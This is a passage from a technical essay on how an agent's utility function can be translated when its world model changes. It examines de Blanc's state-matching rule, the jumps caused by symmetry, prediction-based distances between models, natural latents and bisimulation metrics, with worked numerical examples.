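| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
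| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

and this φ⁻¹:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends map to the ends, and the new middle cell splits about evenly between the two old interior cells. The translated utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, as de Blanc hoped. The split would matter for other goals. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle cell would have a utility of about 1.5.

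The even split follows from minimizing the divergence. Let w be the middle cell's weight on old cell 2 and 1 − w its weight on old cell 3. Only the weight on old cell 2 leads to the correct next cell when the agent moves right from the middle, and only the weight on old cell 3 does when it moves left, so the probabilities of a correct prediction are 0.715w and 0.715(1 − w). The total divergence for the two moves is lowest when w(1 − w) is highest, at w = 1/2. If w were 0 or 1, one of the probabilities would be zero and the divergence would be infinite.

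To check how well these maps let the old model simulate the new one, suppose the agent moves right from the new middle cell, which takes it to new cell 4. The map φ puts weight 0.503 on old cell 2. The old model moves that weight to old cell 3, and φ⁻¹ sends 0.715 of it to new cell 4. So the correct cell gets a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36. The other half of the middle cell goes through old cell 3 to old cell 4, and then to the new right end, which gets 0.496, so the simulation's most likely prediction is wrong.

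| Starting cell | Probability of the correct cell after moving left | Probability of the correct cell after moving right |
|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.715 |
| New 2 | 1 | 0.283 |
| New 3 | 0.355 | 0.360 |
| New 4 | 0.270 | 1 |
| New 5 | 0.715 | 1 |

De Blanc notes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This holds for the end cells, but the new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. The same loss affects repeated round trips, which a later section covers. The loss doesn't affect this agent's goal, because the only cell the agent cares about maps perfectly. So a map can preserve one set of values exactly while simulating the rest of the world badly.

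### Maps that tie

The published maps score about 6.88 on the criterion as the text describes it, but they are not optimal. The score drops to about 6.79, with the translated utilities unchanged, if φ splits the middle cell exactly in half and φ⁻¹ sends each old interior cell to its own counterpart with weight 0.71 and to the middle cell with weight 0.29.

But the blended cell need not be in the middle. We could treat new cell 2 as half old cell 1 and half old cell 2, and match the remaining cells in order. We could also treat new cell 4 as half old cell 3 and half old cell 4. In each case, φ⁻¹ sends the two old cells concerned to their own counterparts with weight 0.71 and to the blended cell with weight 0.29. All three pairs of maps have the same score, but they don't all give the same values:

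| Blended cell | Score for movements | Score for readings | Total | Translated utilities of new cells 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 2 | 5.76 | 1.04 | 6.79 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| New 3 | 6.79 | 0 | 6.79 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| New 4 | 5.76 | 1.04 | 6.79 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 |

A blend next to an end makes movements easier to predict, because walking into the wall hides some of the confusion. It makes readings harder to predict by exactly the same amount, because the blended cell looks like the interior but is half matched with an end.

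The agent still prefers the right end under all three maps. But if it could choose between standing in new cell 4 for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the right end and a 60% chance of the left, it would choose cell 4 under the last map and the gamble under the other two.

A tie like this makes jumps possible. Suppose that in both models the right end very occasionally gives the interior reading. Confusing the right end with its neighbour is then penalised slightly less, so the map that blends new cell 4 scores better than the other two. If the left end is unreliable instead, the map that blends new cell 2 scores best. Moving the sensor error from one end to the other therefore switches the utility of new cell 4 between 0.5 and 0, however small the error is, unless some fourth map scores better than all three. De Blanc's rule thus appears to be discontinuous even in his own example,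 where neither model has any symmetry that preserves the names of the actions.

### Symmetric models

The labelling and isomorphism requirements contradict each other for any model with a non-trivial automorphism, that is, a symmetry that moves at least one state. Let M be such a model and α the symmetry, and suppose that M is both the old model and the new one. The rule returns some map φ. Now rename the states of the new copy according to α. Because α is a symmetry, the renamed tables are identical to the originals, so the rule has the same input as before and must return the same φ. But the labelling requirement says that the map has to follow the renaming. Both can be true only if

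φ(α(s)) = φ(s) for every state s.

Since α moves some state, φ sends two different states to the same place, so it is not an isomorphism.

For the coin under the cup from the first section, a rule that uses only structure must map both heads and tails to an even mixture of old heads and old tails. An agent that gave heads utility 1 and tails utility 0 would then give both 0.5, even though its world model had not changed.

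Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, state the general principle for neural networks, that the output of an equivariant function must have at least the symmetry of its input. A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way. They illustrate the principle with the energy curve x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which is symmetric about zero and has two lowest points, at 1 and −1. A network that is equivariant under this reflection returns their average, 0, which is the top of the hump between them, and can't return either lowest point.

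Averaging the maps for the coin causes a similar problem. If the coin never turns over, matching heads with heads scores zero, the best possible score under de Blanc's criterion, and so does matching heads with tails. An even mixture of the two maps scores 4 ln 2, or about 2.8, for each action the agent can take, because it loses the information about which way up the coin is.

De Blanc's rule minimises the score rather than taking the average. For the coin, it has two equally good answers. They respect the symmetry only as a set, and hill climbing from a random start would find one or the other by chance. Xie and Smidt deliberately do something similar when several outputs are equally correct. They give the network an extra, randomly sampled input that determines which one it produces. This is reasonable in physics, because a magnet that cools with no external field can end up pointing in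 any direction. It is harder to accept for an agent's goals, because half of the agents that preferred heads would end up preferring tails.

### A jump at the point of symmetry

Exact symmetries may be rare in models that an agent learns from data, but they also cause problems for models that are nearly symmetric.

Suppose a world is permanently in one of two hidden states, c or d. In the old model, a signal appears at each step with probability 0.6 in c and 0.4 in d. The agent gives c utility 1 and d utility 0. In the new model, the probabilities are 1/2 + t in c and 1/2 − t in d, for some small t.

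If t is positive, new c is the state that signals more often, so it matches old c. If t is negative, new d signals more often, and the best match goes crosswise. De Blanc's score confirms this. Matching crosswise costs more than matching by name by

4 · (t · L(0.1) + 0.1 · L(t)), where L(t) = ln((1/2 + t) / (1/2 − t)),

and this difference has the same sign as t. At t = 0.01, matching by name costs 0.066 and matching crosswise costs 0.098. At t = −0.01 the two costs are exchanged. A blend of the two does worse than either, because the states are permanent and a blurred map would predict that the world might switch between them.

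So when t falls from 0.01 to −0.01, no probability in the model changes by more than 0.02, but the utility of c drops from 1 to 0 and that of d rises from 0 to 1. However small we make this change in t, the utilities still jump by 1. If we compare utilities state by state, the rule is discontinuous at t = 0.

The near-isomorphism requirement does not prevent this. If the old probabilities had been 0.501 and 0.499, the old and new models would be nearly isomorphic on both sides of zero, and matching by name and matching crosswise would both be near-isomorphisms. De Blanc requires the map to be close to some isomorphism, but not to stay close to the same one as the model changes. Berge's theorem allows the same behaviour in an agent's choices, since the best score can change continuously while the map that achieves it switches.

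No rule that meets the isomorphism requirement can make the map a continuous function of both models together. Write N(t) for the new model with a given t, and suppose the old model is N(s) for some positive s. If the new model is also N(s), the only isomorphism matches the states by name, and if it is N(−s), the only isomorphism matches them crosswise. The rule has to return these two maps however small s is. But as s shrinks to zero, both pairs of models approach the same pair, N(0) and N(0), so the map can't be continuous there.

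### Comparing up to relabelling

The jump in the example disappears if we compare the model and the utility function together. At both t = 0.01 and t = −0.01, the state that signals 51% of the time has utility 1 and the state that signals 49% of the time has utility 0. The agent's values seem to reverse only because the names c and d swap.

When two models have the same number of states and each is paired with a utility function, the distance between the pairs can be defined as the smallest ε for which some one-to-one matching of states makes all corresponding transition probabilities, observation probabilities and utilities differ by at most ε. The pairs at t = 0.01 and t = −0.01 are at distance zero from each other, and both are at distance 0.01 from the pair at t = 0, whichever state is worth 1 there. Unlike the free matching in the previous section, this matching must also fit the dynamics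 and readings, so it can only exchange states that barely differ in the model.

This comparison doesn't require standard names for the states. An agent that wanted them could number its states by how often they signal, which would work as long as the states differed in only one number. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no continuous method can put a set of points in a standard order when each point has two or more coordinates.

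We can see why with two points at opposite ends of a stick. Rotating the stick by half a turn swaps the points, so the pair of positions is the same as at the start. A continuous method would have to keep the label "number one" on the same point throughout the rotation. The label would then end up at the opposite position, even though the two positions are the same as before.

Dym and colleagues avoid this by averaging over several orderings, with weights that change continuously. For ten distinct points in a plane, an unweighted average preserves continuity only if it includes all 3,628,800 orderings, but a weighted one needs at most 18. An agent could do the same with translation maps. If the weight on matching by name rises steadily from 0 at t = −0.05 to 1 at t = 0.05, the utility of c also rises from 0 to 1, passing through 0.5 at t = 0, where the agent is indifferent. But this violates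 the isomorphism requirement. An agent whose old and new models both had t = 0.02 would get utilities of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0, even though its model had not changed.

Some jumps also remain when models are compared up to relabelling. Suppose the signal is a red lamp, and the new model adds a green lamp that lights 70% of the time in c and 30% of the time in d. In the old model, the green lamp lit half the time in both states. The green lamp therefore favors neither match, and the red lamp still determines which one is chosen. When t passes through zero, the agent switches from valuing the state where the green lamp lights 70% of the time to valuing the state where it lights 30% of the time. Relabelling can't remove this jump, because the green lamp now distinguishes the two states.

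Relabelling also fails if something outside the tables ties the agent to a particular state. De Blanc's tables don't include the world's current state. If the agent is 90% sure that the world is in c, its expected utility falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as t passes through zero. Relabelling the states would also relabel them in the agent's belief, so the drop would remain.

### When the evidence supplies the map

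One forum commenter on de Blanc's paper objected that an agent rarely needs to construct φ, because the evidence that leads it to adopt a new model usually suggests how the two models correspond. Special relativity, for instance, replaced the old range of possible velocities with one limited by the speed of light, but it also included rules for how velocities combine and how accelerations change them, so a physicist with goals about velocity would know how to carry them over.

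Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, makes a similar point using bridge laws, an idea from the philosophy of science. A bridge law connects the terms of one theory with those of another, such as the law that identifies heat with the motion of molecules. If the agent knows a bridge law that applies, moving its goals to the new model is straightforward. Pärnpuu expects the step to quantum physics to be harder because it requires observations of the thing in question and a broader understanding of the new theory.

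The objection is right in many cases, and it shows the problem with relying on structure alone. A record of which old state became which new one can break a tie between maps, just as an external field gives a magnet a definite direction to point in. If the agent with states c and d has only collected more data and revised c's signal probability from 0.51 to 0.49, it can keep matching c with c, and its values don't jump.

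However, whether it should do so depends on what its goal was. If c was the state in which some particular event had happened, keeping the name is right. If the agent cared only about being in the state that signals more often, switching, as the structural rule does, is right. The old utility table contains only the letter c and the number 1, so we can't tell from it which goal the agent had.

The evidence may also leave part of the map open. An agent could discover the fifth cell by counting its steps from one end of the corridor to the other. It would then know that there is one more cell than it thought, but not which interior cell is the extra one. The readings at the ends are enough for an agent that wants to stand at the right end, but they don't help one whose goal was to stand in old cell 3.

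In other cases there is no evidence to use. De Blanc suggests that programmers could write a utility function for one model they understand and, before turning the agent on, have it translated automatically to every other model the agent might adopt. The agent would not yet have observed anything. Similarly, Zubia and Jansen's point about renaming implies that an agent that fits a new model from scratch gets arbitrary names for its hidden states, so it has no record of what each state used to be. These cases still require a structural rule.

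An agent with some evidence about the correspondence can do better by averaging over the possible maps than by picking the likeliest one. Suppose it is 51% sure that new c is old c, which has a utility of 1, and otherwise thinks that new c is old d, which has a utility of 0. If slightly different evidence lowered the 51% to 49%, picking the likelier match would drop the utility of new c from 1 to 0, while averaging would lower it only from 0.51 to 0.49. Here the weights are probabilities, so the average is an ordinary expected utility.

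## Measuring distance by predictions

De Blanc's rule matches the states of one model to the states of another, and its result jumps when the best match changes. The agent's actions and observations stay the same when its model changes, so we could ignore the states and compare only the two models' predictions.

### The worst policy and the average one

Choose a policy π and a number of steps T. Under that policy, a model M gives a probability to every history of T actions and observations. A second model N gives probabilities to the same histories, even if it shares no states with M, so we can take the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. If we use the policy on which the models differ most, we get

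d_T(M, N) = max TV(M^π, N^π), over all policies π,

where M^π is the distribution over histories that M gives under π. This is a pseudometric, because total variation distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality for each policy, and taking the maximum preserves both properties.

Suppose the room starts cold and the agent heats it once. With a success rate of 0.90, the lamp lights with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. With a success rate of 0.89, the probability is 0.851. If the agent waits instead, the probability is 0.05 in both models. So d₁ is 0.009, but an agent that always waited would observe no difference.

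We could average over policies instead, but then the result depends on how much weight each policy gets. Suppose a vault opens for one four-digit code, and two models disagree about which code it is. The models make opposite predictions about what happens if the agent enters either of the two disputed codes, so the worst-policy distance is 1. The average over all 10,000 codes, weighted equally, is 0.0002. If the agent has one attempt and opening the vault is worth 1, planning with the wrong model gets it 0 instead of 1, even though the average distance between the models is tiny.

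The worst-policy distance limits such losses. If the agent's utility depends on the history and has range R, the expected utility of any policy differs between the models by at most R · d_T. An agent that plans with the wrong model therefore loses at most 2R · d_T, by the argument given after Berge's theorem.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence can replace total variation distance, and it has the advantage of adding up over time. The policy is the same in both models, so the action probabilities cancel in the log-ratio. This leaves a sum over the steps of the expected divergence between the models' predictions of the next observation. The sum can still be infinite.

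### How far ahead the agent looks

If one model of a coin assigns heads a probability of 0.50 and another assigns it 0.51, the divergence between them is about 0.0002 nats per flip (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

| Number of flips | Total divergence in nats | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
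| 10,000 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.998 |

Over an infinite sequence, the total variation distance is exactly 1. By the law of large numbers, the long-run share of heads is 0.50 with probability 1 under the first model and with probability 0 under the second. The distance is also 1 for any other two different biases, however close, so every coin model is isolated.

With an infinite horizon, the continuity condition rules nothing out. An agent that repeatedly lets the room cool and then reheats it will eventually learn the heater's success rate to any precision. Any two different success rates are therefore at distance 1, so even the earlier rule that reversed the agent's wishes at a success rate of 0.9 is continuous.

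A finite horizon of T steps avoids the problem, but then two models that agree for those T steps are at distance zero, even if a dam bursts at step T + 1 in one of them and holds in the other.

Discounting is a compromise. For some γ between 0 and 1, we can define

d(M, N) = Σ (1 − γ)γ^(T−1) · d_T(M, N), summing over T = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

For coins with biases p and q, d_T is at least |p − q| and at most T · |p − q|. The discounted distance therefore lies between |p − q| and |p − q| / (1 − γ), so it gives the ordinary topology on biases for every γ below 1. At γ = 0.99, the coins with biases 0.50 and 0.51 are about 0.07 apart, and two models that differ only in whether a dam bursts at step 1,000 are about 0.00004 apart.

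We could also use the average divergence per step, which stays at 0.0002 nats for the two coins however long the sequence is. But over an infinite horizon, this average is zero for models that differ by a finite amount at only one step, so a finite difference in their predictions about a one-time flood would not affect the distance.

The predictions alone do not determine the right horizon. It seems reasonable to set it using the rate at which the agent discounts its own future, so that differences the agent hardly cares about can count as small. If the agent doesn't discount at all, the horizon becomes infinite again.

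### Models with identical predictions

Suppose an agent watches two fair bits that agree 90% of the time. In one model, a hidden fair bit C causes both. Each visible bit copies C but flips with probability a, independently of the other. The visible bits disagree when exactly one of them flips, so 2a(1 − a) = 0.1, which gives a ≈ 0.053. In the other model, there is no hidden bit, and the second visible bit copies the first directly, with a 10% chance of flipping. Both models give probability 0.45 to each of 00 and 11 and 0.05 to each of 01 and 10.

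If the agent wants C to be 1, its goal refers to something that only the first model contains. But the distance between the models is zero, so a continuous rule has to give the agent the same values in both.

The distance is zero only because the agent can't change the bits. If it could set the first bit to 1, the second bit would be 1 with probability 0.9 under direct influence and 0.5 under a common cause, so the worst-policy distance would be at least 0.4. Giving the agent more actions can therefore create a positive distance between models that look identical to a passive observer.

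However, for every model there is another that has no hidden states and makes the same predictions under every policy. Its states are the histories of actions and observations. For the room, these would be records such as "heated, lamp lit", and none of them would be called warm. The agent can still carry over its liking for warmth by averaging. After it heats a cold room once, the room is warm with probability 0.994 if the lamp is lit and 0.321 if it is dark, so these numbers become the utilities of the two histories. The lamp is lit with probability 0.86, so the expected utility of heating is still 0.86 × 0.994 + 0.14 × 0.321, or about 0.9.

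A third model has no room. Instead, a machine drives the lamp according to the same probabilities. An agent that cares about warm rooms should find nothing to value in this model. But all three models are at distance zero from each other, so a continuous rule must give each policy the same expected utility in all three. In effect, the rule can only assign utilities to histories, which is the solution de Blanc rejected.

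### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from the same difficulty, which they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine: models with identical predictions can have completely different internal structures. But they point out that concepts seem to converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise. They therefore ask which latent variables are certain to survive a change of model.

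They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same joint distribution to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable mediates between the observations if they are independent given its value, which means it accounts for everything they have in common. It is redundant if either observation alone is enough to recover it. A natural latent is a latent variable that meets both conditions.

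*A visual guide to natural latents* gives the example of a field of sunflowers and tulips. The sunflowers are tall and yellow, and the tulips are short and red, so height and colour are correlated across the field. Within each species they are independent, and we can tell the species from either one. Species is therefore a natural latent of height and colour. Wentworth and Lorell's own example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature accurately from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed states of distant chunks are roughly independent.

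Their first theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose L mediates between the observations X₁ and X₂, and Z is redundant, meaning that each observation alone reveals it. L must contain all the information that the observations share, which includes Z.

This reasoning also works when the conditions hold only approximately. Write H(Z | L) for the entropy of Z given L, which is the average uncertainty about Z, in bits, that remains once we know L. Write I(X₁; X₂ | L) for the information, also in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once we know L. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem from standard inequalities, and the argument can run as follows:

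- The uncertainty about Z given L is the part that X₁ would resolve plus the part that would remain: H(Z | L) = I(Z; X₁ | L) + H(Z | L, X₁). The second term is at most H(Z | X₁).
- Given L, X₁ can't carry more information about Z than about Z and X₂ together. So I(Z; X₁ | L) is at most I(X₂; X₁ | L) + I(Z; X₁ | L, X₂).
- The last of these terms is at most H(Z | X₂), because X₁ can't resolve more uncertainty about Z than there is.

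Adding these up gives

H(Z | L) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | L) + H(Z | X₁) + H(Z | X₂).

The first term on the right measures how far L falls short of mediating, and the other two measure how far Z falls short of being redundant. If all three are zero, L determines Z exactly.

Wentworth and Lorell's translatability theorem follows. If Alice's latent variable mediates, then it is natural if and only if it is a function of every mediating latent variable that Bob might use. The theorem above proves that a natural latent variable is such a function. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂, or he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, so it is redundant and therefore natural.

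An agent whose utility depends on a natural latent can therefore carry that utility over to any model with the same predictions, as long as the new model's latent variables explain why the two observations are related. In that case, treating the two models as zero distance apart causes no problem for the agent's values. This is not guaranteed for goals about a coin that nobody can ever see, or about whether a machine suffers. One commenter on *Natural Latents* notes that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining.

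### How the errors add up

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol doesn't know a coin's bias and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which is heads or tails depending on which came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first median is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it.

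Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within roughly 0.03, and Carol assigns a probability of about 0.06 to the bias being that close to one half. The second batch leaves about one bit of uncertainty about the first median in that range, and hardly any outside it.

With a single error of 0.058 bits for both batches, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. For a variable with two values, the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the remaining entropy in bits. So if Carol cared about the median and her utilities ranged from 0 to 1, translating her goal into one about the bias would introduce an average error of at most 0.03.

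The hidden bit C mediates exactly between the two visible bits, but each visible bit matches C with a probability of only about 0.947, so seeing one of them leaves about 0.30 bits of uncertainty about C. In the direct-influence model, the first visible bit can serve as the mediator. An agent that wanted C to be 1 could therefore want the first bit to be 1 instead, although that bit would differ from C about 5% of the time.

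It could also use both bits and average, as it did with the room:

| Visible bits | Probability | Utility if the agent values the first bit | Expected utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 00 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.003 |

The second bit lets the agent tell when its best guess about C is unreliable, although the guess is still wrong just as often, about 5% of the time. The second bit resolves about 0.17 of the 0.30 bits of uncertainty that remain after the first, and the other 0.13 remain whatever the agent sees.

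More observations would help. If the agent saw five noisy copies of C on each side instead of one, their majority would be wrong only about 0.14% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations for a similar reason. You can learn little about a die's bias from a single roll, but two batches of 500 rolls give almost the same estimate of it.

### Rare states

All of these bounds are averages over what the agent expects to observe. If the agent is completely unsure about a two-valued variable in a state with probability one in a million, that state adds only a millionth of a bit to the entropy. This is fine for an agent that only watches, but an agent that pursues a goal may find the rare state and make it common.

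Suppose the agent adopts the direct-influence model after only watching the two bits, and then gains the ability to set the first one. It sets the bit to 1 and considers its goal achieved. If the common-cause model is right, C is still 1 only half the time. The error rises from 5% to 50% because the agent's action broke the correlation that made the first bit a good substitute.

In *A visual guide to natural latents*, Alice counts a plant as a tulip if it is less than 1 metre tall and mainly reflects light of 650 to 750 nanometres. Bob's category, "snark", has a height limit of 1.2 metres and a slightly wider range of wavelengths. In the field, the two categories cover nearly the same plants. But an agent that tried to grow as many snarks as possible might produce red plants 1.1 metres tall, which Alice would not count as tulips.

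We could require the mediation and redundancy errors to be small under every policy, not just on average under one. The bounds would then hold whatever the agent did, but fewer variables would qualify. For example, C, the common cause of the two bits, would not qualify, because once the agent sets the first bit, that bit carries no information about C. The bounds also don't account for how much each error matters. A translation with a low error rate could still make a serious mistake if the one state it gets wrong contains enormous suffering.

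### When predictions nearly agree

Continuity is about models that are close together, but the translatability theorem requires the models to make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their results are not always robust when the predictions agree only approximately.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample. A channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so the divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. The whole input is very nearly a natural latent for Alice, while a variable that contains no information is very nearly one for Bob. The error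 in each case is about a billionth of a bit, but the two latents differ by a million bits of information.

This example rules out a Lipschitz bound in terms of divergence, but it doesn't rule out plain continuity. Fifty bits is a small divergence compared with a million, but the total variation distance between the two sets of predictions is almost 1, since Alice is nearly sure that output and input match and Bob is nearly sure that they don't. The example also stops working if we shrink the divergence to zero. With N bits in the channel and a probability of 2⁻ᴹ for the other hypothesis, the errors are about N · 2⁻ᴹ bits and the divergence is about M bits, so keeping the errors small requires M to be larger than the base-2 logarithm of N. There is no Lipschitz bound because N can still be vastly larger than M.

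Some commenters on the post doubt that the jump is a fault, since a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers think about the brain. One of them suggests that the distance between models should account for interventions. The worst-policy distance does this for interventions that the agent can carry out. Another suggestion is that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses about the channel separate, find the natural latents of each, and assign probabilities to the hypotheses. This resembles the earlier answer about the machine that might suffer.

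*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) supports the same conclusion. If a latent variable stays natural for a mixture of distributions when the mixture's weights change, it is also approximately natural for each of those distributions. Neither Alice's nor Bob's latent variable passes this test, so an agent could treat failure as a warning that a goal depends on which hypothesis is true.

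The agent can partly repair this by constructing a latent variable from fresh values, one drawn for each observation from its distribution given the other observations. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's variables still differ by about a million bits of information, but what they imply about the observations differs by only about 100 bits on average. An addition to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proves a general bound for this construction, but the bound grows with the number of observed variables, and the post describes it as mediocre.

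*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) uses short computer programs instead of probabilities. A customer points at an unfamiliar drink, and the bartender has to work out which kind of drink the customer means. Both have seen the same drinks and look for the shortest program that reproduces the data. A string meets the mediation condition if it contains everything the drinks have in common, and the redundancy condition if it contains only what each drink reveals. If the customer and the bartender each find a string that meets both conditions, a short program can turn either string into the other.

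This version doesn't require the two to make the same predictions, because they share a fixed set of data instead. But no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, and the post assumes that both already divide the world into the same individual drinks. The post also warns that there may be no natural latent to find.

### When natural latents don't exist

The two visible bits have no exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains why by comparing three measures of what two variables have in common:

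- The largest variable that someone could compute with certainty from either one alone, which Peter Gács and János Körner studied in 1973. For the two bits it contains 0 bits, because every combination of values is possible.
- The mutual information, which is 0.531 bits.
- The least information that a variable must carry about the two in order to mediate exactly between them, which Aaron Wyner studied in 1975. This is 0.873 bits, and the common cause C achieves it.

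An exact natural latent exists only when all three measures are equal, and a little noise is enough to prevent that. If the second bit is a perfect copy of the first, both contain the same 1-bit natural latent. Suppose that 1% of the time a new random bit replaces the copy. The total variation distance from the original model is just 0.005 and the mutual information is still 0.955 bits, but the first measure drops from 1 to 0. If a rule translated only exact natural latents, the agent's goal would be lost as soon as there was any noise. Accepting errors up to some threshold would only move this abrupt change to the threshold.

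*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) measures how small the errors can be. It counts the redundancy error slightly differently, as the part of a latent variable that the other observation would reveal, which was 0.17 bits for C. For any pair of observations, the two redundancy errors add up to

(information in the latent variable about both) − (mutual information) + (mediation error).

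For C this is 0.873 − 0.531 + 0, or 0.34 bits, which is twice 0.17.

For two normally distributed measurements with correlation ρ, the smallest error for each measurement under exact mediation is ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits. This is 0.42 bits at a correlation of 0.8 and approaches half a bit as the correlation approaches 1. But at a correlation of exactly 1, the measurements are identical and the error drops to zero. So the quality of the best shared concept is itself discontinuous in the predictions.

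Accepting a small mediation error considerably reduces the redundancy error. At a correlation of 0.8, leaving 0.05 bits of the shared information unexplained reduces the redundancy error from 0.42 to about 0.26 bits. But when the measurements are nearly identical, the larger of the two errors can't be much less than a fifth of a bit.

Half a bit may not matter much for values. The post finds the same error for two equally long runs of rolls of a die with an unknown bias, no matter how long the runs are. Doubling the data always halves the variance of the estimate, which corresponds to half a bit. But the estimate keeps improving as the data grows. For a nearly fair coin, it is typically off by about 0.016 after 1,000 flips and 0.0016 after 100,000. If an agent's utility rises smoothly with the bias, the error in its estimated utility shrinks in the same way, while the half bit does not change.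 The half bit would be a problem only for an agent that cared about ever finer details of the bias.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* allows latent variables that contain some randomness of their own, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorem needs one that the observations nearly determine. It is still unknown whether the first kind can always be replaced with the second. Wentworth and Lorell believed in 2025 that they had proved it can, but the proof had a fatal flaw.

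### Different sensors and actions

So far both models have had the same actions and observations. But if the agent replaces its thermometer with an infrared camera, the old model predicts temperature readings and the new one predicts images. The two models no longer assign probabilities to the same histories, so d_T is undefined.

We could choose a map from images to thermometer readings and compare the predictions after applying it. The distance then depends on the map, and choosing the map that gives the smallest distance can make unrelated predictions agree. If the thermometer reads "warm" half the time and the camera shows a cat half the time, mapping only cat images to "warm" makes the predictions for any single moment identical. The same problem arises when we match states freely to make two utility functions agree.

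A good map between two agents' models has to reflect how their instruments relate to the world. One agent's latent variable can be another's observation. For example, temperature is latent for an agent that sees only a lamp, but observed by an agent that has a thermometer. To connect their models, someone has to locate one agent's instruments in the other's model, or put both sets of instruments into a third model detailed enough to contain them. People explain concepts to each other without first agreeing on such a model, so it may not always be necessary.

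When the agent can use both instruments for a while, it can learn how their readings are related and look for a natural latent of the pair. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* uses the example of two cameras in opposite corners of a room that contains an elephant. The images have little in common pixel by pixel, but an agent could recognise the elephant from either camera. A goal about the elephant could therefore survive the switch from one camera to the other, while a goal about the exact position of its trunk might not if only the old camera could see it. If the agent never has both cameras at once, it has to infer how they are related from its model of the room, and that model may be what has just changed.

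## Measuring distance by bisimulation

Bisimulation compares the hidden states of two models, whereas a predictive distance compares only the observations they predict. Two states are bisimilar if they look the same now and lead, under every action, to states that are also bisimilar. This relation can be used to define a distance between models that share no states. In its usual form, however, that distance requires the rewards in both models, and the rewards in the new model are what a translation of values has to supply.

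### Exact bisimulation

Computer scientists introduced bisimulation around 1980 to decide when two processes behave alike, and Larsen and Skou extended it to probabilistic processes in 1991. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup 2012, first presented in 2004) uses a version for agents that act and collect rewards. In this version, a bisimulation sorts a model's states into classes so that, for every action, any two states in the same class give the same reward and have the same probability of moving into each class. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class.

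To find the classes, we can start with everything in one class and split it whenever two of its members differ. De Blanc's corridors make a good test, with the reading in each cell taking the place of the reward. Put the four old cells and the five new ones together:

- The readings split the nine cells into left ends, right ends and interior cells.
- New cell 3 leaves the interior class, because it is the only interior cell that isn't next to an end. The others split into those beside a left end (old 2 and new 2) and those beside a right end (old 3 and new 4).
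- Old 2 and new 2 separate, because a step to the right leads from old 2 to a cell beside the right end, and from new 2 to the new middle cell. Old 3 and new 4 separate for the mirror-image reason.
- The ends separate, because their neighbours now differ.

So no cell in one corridor is bisimilar to any cell in the other, although the corridors are obviously similar.

A tiny change in one probability has the same effect. Suppose the heaters in two kinds of cold room, A and B, run constantly and succeed at each step with probability 0.90. A and B are bisimilar, but they wouldn't be if B's probability were 0.89, or even 0.8999. Ferns and colleagues object that the probabilities in a model usually come from experiments, so an equivalence that needs exact agreement is of little practical use. It is also of little use for testing continuity. If bisimilar models were at distance 0 and all others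 at distance 1, any rule that treated bisimilar models alike would count as continuous.

### Rewards now and transport later

Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a number. Leaving out some optional weights, their distance is

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ · T(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ],

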